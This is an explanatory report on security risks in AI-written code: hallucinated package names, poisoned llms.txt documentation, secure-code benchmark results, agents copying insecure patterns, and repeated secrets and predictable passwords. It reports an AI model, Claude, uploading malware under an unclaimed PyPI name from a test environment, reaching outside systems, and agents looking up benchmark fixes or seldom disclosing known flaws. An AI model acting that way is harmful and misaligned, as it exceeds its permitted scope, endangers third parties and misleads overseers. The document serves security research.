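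The researchers also tested two agent programs with five model configurations, according to the Japanese news report *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026). In some cases, an agent given only a company's name and a task found the documentation itself and installed an unregistered package from it.

The researchers took no data through their own packages, but they found that an outsider had already registered one of the names, which was a command in the documentation of Clerk, a company that provides login services. 三村 reports that the outsider's npm package sent information about the user's machine to an external server. Clerk corrected its documentation after the researchers told it. The package is evidence that unclaimed names in documentation have attracted at least one person with apparently bad intentions, but not that an agent installed it or that anyone suffered a loss.

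### Evidence of malicious use

To establish that criminals have used slopsquatting, an investigator would need to show that models suggested the name before anyone registered it, that the package was malicious, and that somebody installed it because of a model. None of the known malicious packages meets all three conditions.

The malicious package in Churilov's study meets the first two, since models had invented its name before it existed. He reports no installations, and the person who registered it may have found the name elsewhere. Aikido describes the malicious npm package unused-imports as "potentially" a deliberate case, and npm has since blocked the name. OpenSourceMalware, a podcast about malicious packages, gives another example that was still available on npm with 168,000 downloads. The download count doesn't show whether a model invented the name first, or how many downloads followed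 a model's advice.

A package with a malware record may have come from a researcher rather than a criminal. OpenSourceMalware reports that between October 2024 and January 2025, 25–41% of the malicious packages entering OSV, a public database, came from researchers seeking rewards for finding flaws. Churilov used OSV, so researchers may also have registered some of the names he found with a malware history.

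In the best-documented case of malware reaching outsiders through an unclaimed package name, the attacker was Claude, an AI model. While working in a test environment, Claude found a document telling developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. It opened an account on the real PyPI and uploaded malware under that name to try to get the code to run inside the test environment. Sophos, a security company, says that 15 outside systems downloaded the package in the hour or so before it disappeared. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs PyPI packages to analyse them, and the code ran there. The name came from the test document and was not invented by a model, but the incident shows how quickly a new package can reach machines whose owners have never heard of it.

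According to the blog getcommit.dev, attackers also try to steer models towards malicious packages that already exist, for example by choosing package names that match what developers ask their assistants for.

Few victims have been confirmed, even though the attack is cheap. Churilov estimates that his survey of five models cost about $1,160 in fees, and registering a package is free. Attackers may have had easier options, such as taking over packages that many programs already use. Cases could also go unnoticed. An investigator can find the malicious package on an infected computer but may have no record of the conversation in which a model recommended it. The researchers who tested the llms.txt files learned that agents were involved only because their packages recorded it, and a criminal would have no reason to add that feature.

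## How often coding agents write vulnerable code

A model can introduce a security flaw by writing insecure code, even if it names no bad packages. Researchers measure how often this happens with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that every model attempts under the same conditions. In published results, recent models completed from about 4% to 68% of tasks securely, and much of that range comes from differences between the benchmarks.

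### The 2021 Copilot study

The first systematic measurement tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested the next lines of code as a programmer typed. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) wrote 89 unfinished programs, each with an obvious but insecure way to continue, and asked Copilot for up to 25 continuations of each. About 40% of the 1,689 usable programs that resulted were vulnerable. The researchers looked for flaws with CodeQL, a static analysis tool (one that searches code for known insecure patterns without running it), and read the code themselves where CodeQL's results were inconclusive.

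The study showed that Copilot often wrote insecure code on tasks chosen for their security risk, but not how often it does so in everyday programming. The researchers checked each program only for the weakness its task was meant to bring out, so they would have missed any others. They also didn't test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws or whether the programs worked, so a program that didn't work could count as secure.

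### The Last Secure Code Benchmark

Agents now write and run whole files, so a current test has to cover more than a few lines of code. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started from 150 real vulnerabilities. Public records supplied 115, and security experts rebuilt the other 35 from flaws in their own companies' Java code. The researchers made three tasks from each vulnerability, deleting the functions that contained it in one, the files that contained it in another, and a larger part of the source code in the third. An agent had to write the missing code from a specification that described what the code should do but did not mention security.

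Hidden functional tests then checked that the program worked, and hidden security tests attacked it while it was running. Many of the existing tests for these vulnerabilities only searched the source text, so a model could have passed them by adding the right comment. The researchers wrote new tests and confirmed that vulnerable code still failed them after the fix was pasted in as comments.

The table gives the results in percent. The secure pass rate is the share of tasks on which the code passed both sets of tests, and the last column is the share of working solutions that were also secure.

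| Model | Functional | Secure pass rate | Secure among working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 25.1 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1 | 24.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 22.0 | 24.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3 | 16.4 | 18.0 |

Every task comes from code where somebody had already made a security mistake, and for the public vulnerabilities the researchers favoured large projects and fixes that changed a lot of code, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of agents' everyday code is insecure. But the security tests check only for the original vulnerability, so code that passes them may have other flaws. Some of Claude Fable 5's failures were refusals by Anthropic's safety filter. Alibaba's Qwen team took part in the work, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and specifications, but its middling result doesn't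 suggest that this gave it an advantage.

### One task: a service that mounts drives

One of the Java projects contains a service that mounts drives, which means connecting storage to a server's file system. It runs the operating system's mount command with details the application has stored, such as the source and target paths. In one version of the task, the agent had to rewrite the whole service from a 322-line specification.

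The specification left open how the program should start the command, and the security of the service depended on that choice. A program can join the command and its arguments, such as a file path, into one line of text and pass it to a shell, a program that interprets typed commands. Some characters have a special meaning to a shell, so someone who controls a stored path could use them to make the server run a second command. This weakness is called command injection. If the program instead passes the command and its arguments as a list of separate items, no shell interprets them, and any special characters remain part of the path.

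Claude Fable 5 read the specification and eight related files, wrote 154 lines, checked that the code compiled and finished in about ten minutes. It used a list, and its stated reason was to prevent command injection. GPT-5.6-Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also used a list, while Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 built a line of text for a shell. All six versions passed the functional tests, so a developer who only tried out the service would have had no reason to prefer any of them.

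### Results by type of weakness

The next table combines the results of all six models.

| Type of weakness | What goes wrong | Vulnerabilities | Secure pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads or writes memory it shouldn't | 24 | 34.3 |
| Path and file handling | Users reach or upload files they shouldn't | 24 | 24.3 |
| Injection | The program runs part of a user's input as code | 40 | 23.9 |
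| Deserialization | Loading a data file triggers harmful actions | 7 | 19.0 |
| Access control | Users see or change what isn't theirs | 24 | 18.3 |
| Input validation | The program accepts harmful or excessive input | 16 | 14.6 |
| Server-side request forgery | Users make the server fetch things it shouldn't | 7 | 2.4 |
| Information exposure | The program reveals secret data | 8 | 0.7 |

The last two rows correspond to three secure solutions in 126 attempts and one in 144. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few vulnerabilities of each type, but the models almost never avoided these two. Rates also differed widely within some types. Models avoided injection into operating system commands in 34.7% of attempts, but injection into program code in only 4.9%.

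Wu and colleagues attribute the order to where the information needed to avoid each weakness is found. Checking that a list isn't empty is part of writing a loop well, so a careful programmer does it without thinking about attackers. Whether a user may read a particular file depends on how people will use the program, which isn't clear from the function alone. This explanation fits the results at the top and bottom of the table, although access control did better than input validation. Results also differ by language, from 30.0% for C to 10.4% for PHP, but much of that difference comes from the types of weakness in each language's tasks.

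### Whether the models fail on the same tasks

Wu and colleagues found a large overlap in which tasks the six models secured and which they did not. Of the 450 tasks, 252 were not secured by any model, compared with about 107 expected if each model had succeeded independently of the others at its own overall rate. All six models secured 19 tasks, compared with practically none expected under independence.

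Some of the 252 tasks are not shared vulnerabilities, because code that doesn't work also counts as unsecured. But all six models wrote working code for 271 tasks, and on at least 112 of these, all six versions contained the vulnerability, compared with about 50 if the models had failed independently. This minimum follows from the published figures. The models produced 574 secure solutions, 399 of them on the 271 tasks. The other 175 must be spread over at least 39 other tasks, given how many models secured each task. Overall, 198 tasks had at least one secure solution, so at most 159 of those can be among the 271, which leaves at least 112 with none.

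Some of these tasks may be hard for anyone, so the overlap doesn't prove that the models share bad habits. But Wu and colleagues describe two cases where all six models wrote essentially the same flaw. In one, the models had to write a function for LocalAI, a program for running AI models on one's own server, that fetches a file from an address the user supplies. Every model let that address point to any file on the server. The real fix adds one check that the file is inside the intended folder.

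The other case is syft, a tool that lists the components of a program. The models had to define the settings for a signing key and its password, and all six defined them so that the tool printed the password in its reports. They had copied the format of neighbouring settings, which contained nothing secret. Claude Fable 5 confirmed that the new settings appeared in the report and treated this as correct.

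The models did not always fail on the same tasks. The best model secured 113 tasks, and 198 were secured by at least one of the six. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol secured 62 of the same tasks, about twice the 28 expected if their results were independent, but each also secured about 50 that the other did not. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

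A single model also tends to repeat its failures. Claude Fable 5 secured none of the three tasks for 93 of the 150 vulnerabilities. If its results on the three tasks had been independent, the expected number would have been about 63. This is some evidence that a model's failures recur, although three tasks built around the same vulnerability are not unrelated applications.

### Other benchmarks and newer models

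*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design for SUSVIBES, a benchmark of 186 requests for features in large Python projects, each of which a human programmer had once written with a vulnerability. The most capable combination, Claude 4 Sonnet running in the program SWE-agent, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks and both the functional and security tests on 11.8%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of passing both, at 12.9%.

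Endor Labs, a security company, has since run newer models on tasks from SUSVIBES. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, and Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) give these results in percent:

| Model | Functional | Secure pass rate | Secure among working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3 | 19.6 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6 | 20.1 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7 | 32.4 | 44 |
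| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 34.1 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 43 |

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra do much better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two leaders on the Last Secure Code Benchmark. They write working code more often, and more of that code is secure. But more than half of their working solutions still fail the security tests.

The tasks come from public code, so a model may remember the published fix. Endor Labs therefore counts a solution as a failure if it concludes that the agent recalled the fix or looked it up. This lowers Claude Opus 5's secure pass rate from 46.4% to 32.4% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4%. A language model makes the final decision in each suspicious case, so the corrected figures depend on its judgement. For their own benchmark, Wu and colleagues blocked network access and deleted the projects' histories, which stops an agent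 from looking up a fix but not from remembering one.

Results are higher on another benchmark, BaxBench, which asks a model to write the server side of a web application from scratch. It covers 28 applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, and security experts wrote the attacks that test them. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the highest secure pass rate, at 60%. They then had language models create AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new applications with their own tests and attacks. On these, the same model's secure pass rate was 36%, although its functional rate was almost unchanged at 83%.

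More thorough attacks probably account for much of the drop. When von Arx and colleagues had a model write new attacks for the original 28 applications, those attacks exposed more than twice as many vulnerable solutions in the same code. The researchers inspected all 71 new attacks and judged only one unsound.

Veracode, which sells code-checking tools, reports the highest rates of vulnerable code. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), GPT-5.5 leads 11 new models with secure code on 68% of 80 tasks, and six of the others score between 50% and 53%. The average for more than 100 models tested over four years is 56%, and it has barely changed in that time. Results vary widely across the four languages and four types of vulnerability tested. The secure-code rate is 63% for Python and 30% for Java. It is only 15% for cross-site scripting, in which a website lets one visitor's text run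 as code in another visitor's browser, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026).

### Why the percentages differ

A Veracode pass means less than a pass on the other benchmarks, where a solution must pass functional tests before it can count as secure. Veracode's *OpenAI's Cyber Threat Warning* reports that nearly 99.9% of code compiles and runs, but code that runs may still not do the assigned task.

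The choice of tasks also has a large effect. In *RiskyPy*, Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) generated coding requests and kept those that a small model could fulfil and that led another model to write code with apparent flaws. They then gave the requests to two other small models and scanned the results with Bandit, a static analysis tool. Bandit found no flaws in 5–10% of the programs written for the kept requests, compared with 27–30% of those written for requests the researchers had rejected as too difficult.

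The results of the same experiment depend heavily on the analysis tool. A second static analysis tool, Semgrep, found nothing wrong in about a third of the programs written for the selected requests, three to seven times the share in which Bandit found nothing. Such tools can also miss whole types of weakness. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) used CodeQL to check programs by seven older models for twelve types of weakness, and it found no examples of six of them. CodeQL had no rules for three of those six, so the researchers asked GPT-4o to look for these weaknesses instead.

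Testing code with working attacks avoids most false alarms, because each successful attack demonstrates harmful behaviour. It misses any flaw that the testers didn't think to attack, as the new attacks on BaxBench's applications showed. A test taken from a published fix can also reject a different but equally secure solution. Zhao and colleagues checked their tests for this problem by hand, but Endor Labs still excludes a few of the tasks from its scores because of it.

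Differences between the test tasks evidently affect secure pass rates more than whether the request mentions security. Zhao and colleagues gave agents a general reminder to consider security, and Endor Labs tells them to follow security best practices. Wu and colleagues don't mention security in their main test, yet Claude Fable 5 has a higher secure pass rate there (25.1%) than in Endor Labs' test (19.6%).

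The number of attempts per task has little effect on these results. Wu and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues and Endor Labs each count a single attempt per task. Von Arx and colleagues average three attempts for some models, which makes the estimate steadier but not systematically higher. The percentages would rise if a benchmark counted a task as secure whenever at least one of several attempts succeeded, but a user would benefit only if they could recognise the secure version.

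The agent software that connects a model to the codebase can matter more. On SUSVIBES, Claude 4 Sonnet had a secure pass rate of 11.8% in SWE-agent and 5.9% in Claude Code. Scores on these benchmarks therefore depend on the model, agent software, tasks and tests, so comparisons between models are reliable only when the other three are the same.

### Proposed causes

The oldest explanation is that models learn from insecure code. Pearce and colleagues pointed out that Copilot was trained on public GitHub code, much of it unvetted, and that it produced the most likely continuation, which is not necessarily the best one. They did not test this explanation by changing the training data.

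There is now more direct evidence that models repeat flaws they have seen. In Wu and colleagues' study, security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found that GPT-5.6-Sol often rebuilt a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 produced even more word-for-word copies. In a task from the image library libheif, five models wrote code that checked for an empty list and stopped safely. GPT-5.6-Sol left out that check, as the original code had, and its version crashed.

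Memory of particular projects can't explain everything, though. The 35 Java vulnerabilities came from companies' own code, which the models had presumably never seen. The secure pass rate on those tasks was 17.8%, slightly below the overall average of 21.3%. The models could still have learned the same general patterns elsewhere.

*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (Mou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on high-quality, secure examples makes its code more secure. Extra training on code also helped in the paper's tests of older models. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 with such training, wrote secure code in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for Llama 2. Training on more code therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's code less secure, even if some of the training code has flaws.

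Another explanation, which has experimental support, is that users don't ask for security. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking for secure code, the secure pass rate rose by 16 to 22 percentage points for three of the four models they retested, and by one point for the fourth. Those three models could evidently write secure code more often than they did without the request. But the highest secure pass rate was only 46.2%, and the models still failed almost every task on information exposure and server-side request forgery.

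Mou and colleagues' recognition test doesn't establish their claim that most models recognise vulnerable code well but still write it. About nine in ten of the test's 531 programs seem to have been vulnerable. If so, a model that called every program vulnerable would score 94.64 out of 100. Two of the models scored exactly that, and GPT-4o scored 94.62.

Wu and colleagues suggest that a third cause may be that companies train models to pass functional tests, which reward working code whether or not it is secure. One of their examples fits this explanation well. Kimi-K3 wrote a feature for importing settings from a file, along with 27 checks to test it. While running them, it found and fixed a problem with damaged files that the checks did not cover, then added six more. None of the checks used a malicious file, and the code let such a file run commands on the server. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3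 made the same mistake.

Comparisons between older and newer models give mixed support to the idea that training improves function and neglects security. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro completed twice as many SUSVIBES tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all the tested models could complete, Zhao and colleagues found that only 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% for the older model. Veracode's flat average also fits the idea. Endor Labs' results do not, since the secure share of working solutions rose from 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 42% with GPT-6 Astra. Such comparisons can't isolate the effect of the rewards, because successive models differ in many other ways. Isolating it would require two models that differed only in whether they were also rewarded for secure code.

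## Agents that copy flaws already in a codebase

A coding agent usually works in an existing codebase and reads parts of it before writing anything, so it can pick up flaws from that code as well as from its training. Sun and colleagues tested this by giving agents the same task in versions of a repository that differed only in whether similar existing code was secure. Every agent did worse when that code was insecure, by about 5 to 13 percentage points in one setting and 25 to 49 in the other.

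### The two settings

In the first setting, the agent writes the server side of a new web application. The repository also holds up to five finished applications, which the new one doesn't use and the prompt doesn't mention. Sun and colleagues made 96 tasks by setting each of 24 applications from AutoBaxBench in four programming frameworks. They made a secure and an insecure version of each finished application. Both versions worked, but the insecure one had types of weakness that could also occur in the new application. They also made a version of the repository with no finished applications. To succeed, the new application had to pass all functional and security tests.

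The second setting used five real projects in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The researchers removed a piece of code where such a flaw had once occurred and asked the agent to write it again from a short description. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions of the repository, one where similar code elsewhere in the project followed a secure pattern and one where it followed an insecure pattern. A solution succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw didn't crash it.

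The paper defines vulnerabilities as propagating if the secure pass rate is lower with insecure similar code than with secure similar code or no similar code. The difference between the rates with secure and insecure code, called "the gap" below, measures how strongly existing code influences new code. The definition compares rates, so it doesn't identify which individual flaws an agent copied.

One of the C projects, OpenSC, supports smart cards. The missing code had to add a two-byte identifier to a file path with a fixed maximum length, and the code for another type of card already did this. Only the secure repository's version of that code first checked that the path had room. GPT-5.6 Sol found the existing code in both repositories, wrote that it would apply the same logic, and copied it. In the insecure repository, the copy therefore lacked the check, and the test input crashed the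 program.

### Results by agent

The table shows, in percentage points, how neighbouring applications changed the secure pass rate in the web tasks. Four entries are calculated from figures in the paper.

| Agent's model | Insecure neighbours, compared with none | Secure neighbours, compared with none | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | −4.5 | +1.4 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.1 | +2.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −3.5 | +9.0 | 12.5 |
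| Average | −3.4 | +4.4 | 7.8 |

In the C and C++ tasks, which also tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the gap averaged 35.4 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with a secure pass rate of 91.0% when the similar code was secure and 42.0% when it was insecure. The paper writes these differences with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's relative drop was 54%.

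Chance could explain a single agent's loss in the web tasks, since 2.1 points is about six of the 288 attempts each agent made per condition. But all three agents' results moved in the same direction, and the effects grew with the number of neighbours when the prompt told agents to follow the existing style. Even with that instruction, neighbours whose weaknesses could not occur in the new application made little consistent difference. They should have done harm too if extra code only distracted the agents or used up their time.

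Memory of the original projects is also unlikely to explain the gap between the two versions of each repository. Both versions came from the same project, so memory alone would not produce a gap. GLM 5.3 did often mention recalling the code in its reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source code in half of its C and C++ attempts but failed because it had no network access.

### Why the gap is larger in C and C++

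Putting 3.4 points beside 35.4 exaggerates the contrast, because the first figure compares insecure neighbours with none and the second compares insecure code with secure code. For the web tasks, the difference between insecure and secure code is 7.8 points, which is still less than a quarter of 35.4.

Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to how much the agents need the existing code. In the C and C++ tasks, the agents have to read it to fill in the missing part, while the web applications are independent of one another.

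The selection of tasks probably contributes as well. The researchers searched 804 candidate tasks for similar code elsewhere in the project and found some for 253. They reviewed about 50 of these by hand and kept 20. The 35-point average therefore applies to tasks with a close example to copy, not to C programming in general.

Scoring may matter too. Each C or C++ task tests for one flaw, which a single copied check may prevent. A web application can have several flaws and must also work, so it may fail regardless of what the agent copied from the surrounding code. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

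### What instructions changed

The standard prompt mentioned neither existing code nor security. Telling agents to follow the repository's structure and code style widened the C and C++ gap to between 39 and 55 points. With the same instruction in the web tasks, GLM 5.3 lost 9.0 points when neighbouring code was insecure, up from 4.5, and secure neighbouring code helped more.

Two other instructions, a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code and a reminder to follow security best practices, narrowed the C and C++ gap to between 11 and 32 points. The warning worked better for the two GPT models, and the reminder worked better for the other three. In the web tasks, the warning removed Claude Opus 5's loss from insecure neighbours, reduced GLM 5.3's and left GPT-5.6 Sol's unchanged. It also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours, compared with the instruction to follow the existing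 style. Agents given the warning seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without separating good patterns from bad.

Secure examples could matter more than the security reminder. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in every C and C++ attempt when the similar code was secure, but in only 68% when it was insecure. Without the reminder, it succeeded in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure.

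### Asking the agents about their code

Sun and colleagues then questioned three agents about C and C++ solutions that had reproduced the old flaw. They asked whether the code contained any bugs in one copy of the conversation, and why the agent had written it that way in another.

| Agent's model | Identified the flaw (%) | Cited similar code with a similar flaw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2 | 75.0 |
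| GLM 5.3 | 69.7 | 75.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8 | 78.8 |
| Average | 69.9 | 76.5 |

Agents rarely mentioned the flaw before anyone asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned of it in the final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and Claude Opus 5 did so for 5.9%. The other three models never warned of it.

The first question prompts an agent to look for bugs, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent was aware of the flaw while writing the code. The researchers asked only about vulnerable code, so it's unknown how often the agents would report flaws in secure code. Still, the result suggests that a separate review step could catch many copied flaws.

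An agent's explanation of a flaw is weak evidence of what caused it. The agent writes the explanation afterwards, with the whole conversation available, including the files it read. It could give a plausible reason whether or not those files had influenced it, and consistency with existing code is an easy reason to give.

The comparison between repositories is much better evidence, because only the similar code differed and the result doesn't depend on anything the agent says about itself. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 58% of attempts when that code was insecure and 9% when it was secure. Apart from sampling error, at least 49 of every 58 failures in the insecure repository (84%) would not have happened in the secure one.

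The OpenSC transcripts add some support, since GPT-5.6 Sol said before writing anything that it planned to reuse the neighbouring code. It gave the same reason in the secure repository, where copying was a good choice. Such statements can show that an agent followed an example, but not whether it considered the example's security.

### An experiment that found little copying

In *SoK*, a review of research on AI and code security with new experiments, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) concluded that models do not pick up vulnerabilities from code in their prompts. They showed six models from 2024 and 2025 the vulnerable and repaired versions of 200 C and C++ functions, one at a time, and had them write a new function after each. A language model then judged whether the new function had the same type of weakness as the vulnerable version. It found the weakness in 48.7% of the functions written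 after a vulnerable example and 45.4% after a repaired one. The difference was not statistically significant for any model.

The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 200 functions per group, a test of one model has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 14 points. All six models had higher rates after the vulnerable example, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. Pooling the models and treating every result as independent gives a difference of 3.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7. That interval is compatible with no effect and also with the gaps of 5 to 6 points that Sun and colleagues found for GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5 in the web tasks.

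The difference may be larger than the 3.3 percentage points in the paper's published rates, which don't match its counts. For the average model, the weakness appeared only after the vulnerable example in 47.8 of the 200 functions and only after the repaired one in 31.2, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. Mistakes by the judging model could also have hidden part of any real effect.

The main prompt discouraged copying by telling the model to solve a different problem in a different domain and not to copy the exact logic. Irrelevant neighbours had little effect on Sun and colleagues' agents, so a small effect here is unsurprising. However, Wu, Li and colleagues report consistent results with a prompt that required the same coding patterns and approach to error handling. The choice of problem explains that result less well, although the model could still pick a function in which the flaw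 could not occur.

Sun and colleagues also used newer models, often several examples, and agents that could choose what to read. These differences probably explain much of the disagreement, but confirming that would require running both tests on the same models.

Code editors that suggest a programmer's next change offer further evidence of copying. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested an open model of this kind. When recent edits contained unsafe database queries but the current code used safe ones, the model suggested the unsafe form in 33% of runs. In every run, it carried unsafe handling of file paths from test code into production code. Each result comes from ten cases with no matching secure version for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the model copied the flaw or would have produced it anyway.

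### Repeated copying within one codebase

Sun and colleagues argue that each copied flaw becomes an example for later contributions, so a codebase may steadily become less secure. But they measured only a single contribution. The long-term result depends on how agents respond to a mix of secure and insecure examples.

Suppose new code is vulnerable 9% of the time when it follows a secure example and 58% when it follows an insecure one, as a rough version of GPT-5.6 Sol's results, and nobody repairs anything. If each new piece follows one existing example at random, the vulnerable share *s* settles where

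$$s = 0.09 + 0.49s$$

which is about 18%. A clean codebase would deteriorate to that level, twice the 9% expected if agents followed only secure examples. An entirely insecure codebase would improve to the same level. But if agents follow whichever pattern is more common, a codebase with mostly secure examples settles at 9% and one with mostly insecure examples at 58%. Early flaws would then have a lasting effect.

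Repairs would lower all these figures. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran static analysis on 302,600 commits by AI tools and found that 22.7% of the problems those commits introduced were still in the latest version of the code. Most of the problems (89.3%) made code harder to maintain and were not security flaws, so the figure is weak evidence of how long vulnerabilities last. Human reviewers may also be examining code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that review comments per thousand lines of code were falling in open-source repositories for AI research and development, for both AI-assisted and other changes.

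Copying repeats flaws within a codebase, so an attacker who finds one has a reason to look for it in similar code nearby. Switching to another company's model may not help much, since all five models, from three companies, followed insecure examples. Different models can therefore write the same flaw because they copy the same repository. This may explain why all six models on the Last Secure Code Benchmark wrote the same flaw in syft after copying the format of neighbouring settings.

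### From one project to another

A flaw can reach an unrelated project when a person or an agent copies code containing it. The instruction file that recommended react-codeshift spread to 237 repositories this way, although it contained an invented package name rather than a coding flaw.

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found nearly identical insecure code in unrelated projects and suggests that shared models had spread it. The study used a detector to identify AI-written code. The detector was tested on human code from 2008–2010 and code from modern language models, so its accuracy may partly reflect the difference between old and new code. Programmers who used the same tutorial could also have produced the same insecure code.

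Flaws could also spread through training, if a model writes flawed code, developers publish it, and a later model learns from it. There is some evidence that flawed training code leads to flawed output. In *Quality In, Quality Out* (2025), researchers trained a model on Python functions, 4.98% of which had problems with security, maintainability or coding practice. Of the 551,000 functions the model then wrote, 5.85% had such problems. After training a second model without the flawed examples, the researchers concluded that the quality of training data matters, but their measure covers much more than security.

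In *Taught by the Flawed*, a study focused on security, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained one small model on a full set of Python functions and another on the same set without the 6% that a static analysis tool had flagged. The second model wrote a safer database query, but most of the answers from both models didn't work, and Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak.

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, simulated a feedback cycle by repeatedly training models on code they had generated. In every version, the models ended up writing fewer correct programs than at the start, even when compilers or quality checks filtered the code. In one version, the model judged its own code, and its approval scores rose while correctness fell. The study measured whether programs worked, not whether particular vulnerabilities spread, and real training data also includes code written by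 people.

None of these studies traces a specific vulnerability from one model's output, through a public repository, into the output of a later model. The claim that vulnerabilities spread through training is therefore still an inference. Testing it directly would require access to the later model's training data, which is not public for commercial tools such as Copilot.

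## The same secrets, passwords and access errors in unrelated applications

A model or platform can also give unrelated customers the same flaw without any copying. The best-documented examples are secrets in generated web applications, model-generated passwords, and missing access rules in applications built on the Lovable platform. The evidence on secrets and passwords comes mostly from companies that sell security services and had models generate applications or passwords for testing. The Lovable applications, by contrast, were online and held real people's data.

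### Secrets in 20,000 test applications

For *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher at Invicti, which sells website security scanners, had models from several companies write 20,656 web applications. (Vibe coding means having AI write software from a plain-language description and reading little or none of the code.) The prompts asked for "production-ready" applications and varied the theme, programming language and framework. The string "supersecretkey" appeared in 1,182 of the applications, or 5.7%.

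Many of the applications used strings like this as signing secrets. Many web servers recognise logged-in users by a token, a short text that the browser receives after login and sends back with every later request. The token states who the user is and what role they have, such as customer or administrator. Users can read their tokens and could try to change them, so the server adds a signature calculated from the token's contents and a secret that only the server should know. When a token comes back, the server repeats the calculation. If somebody has changed "customer" to "administrator", the signature no longer matches and the server rejects the token.

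Anyone who guesses the secret can sign a token for any user and any role, and the server will accept it without a password. The researcher confirmed this on a restaurant-ordering application written by GPT-5, using the secret GPT-5 chose most often to reach the administrator's pages.

Each model had its own set of secrets that it reused, and its own set of ready-made logins with obvious passwords. A few strings, including "supersecretkey", came from several models. Randomly generated secrets would practically never match in a collection this size, so chance can't explain the repeats. Invicti attributes them to models reproducing example secrets from their training data. That is plausible, since people also copy such placeholders from tutorials, but Invicti did not test it.

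The 5.7% is the share of applications in which Invicti found the string anywhere, including in settings files, where an owner might replace it before putting the application online. The share with a broken login could therefore be lower, though it could also be higher because the figure leaves out every other repeated secret.

In other respects the code was better than Invicti had expected. The researcher saw far fewer cases of several well-known flaws, including SQL injection, in which a visitor's input changes a command to the database. Automated tools reported many serious problems, but only a handful of the few dozen that the researcher checked by hand were real.

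Xint, another security product, gave similar results in 2026 on applications that its makers had used AI to write or rework. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*, hard-coded or default secrets accounted for 11 of the 23 critical flaws, while injection flaws were rare. The test covered few applications, and more than half of the 434 flaws came from one existing program that AI had converted and then tried to make more secure.

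### Passwords that models make up

In February 2026 the security company Irregular published *Vibe Password Generation*, a test of passwords written by AI models. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. They got only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash repeated whole passwords less often, but their passwords followed clear patterns. For example, nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with the same letter.

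Language models produce predictable passwords because they write by choosing likely continuations of a text, whereas a good password is unpredictable. Turning up the setting that makes a model's choices more random did not solve the problem. At the highest value Claude allows, its most common password still came up twice in ten requests.

GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords in code, repeated the test with 40 models and 200 passwords from each. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were unique. The GPT-5 models never repeated a password, but theirs still followed patterns. A Llama model put the same six characters into 96% of its passwords. Models from different companies also shared some patterns. One four-character sequence appeared in an average of 13% of the passwords from four companies' models.

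### The strength of a password in bits

The usual measure of a password's strength is its entropy, which describes how unpredictable the choice was. If the possible values have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice among *N* equally likely values has log₂ *N* bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities.

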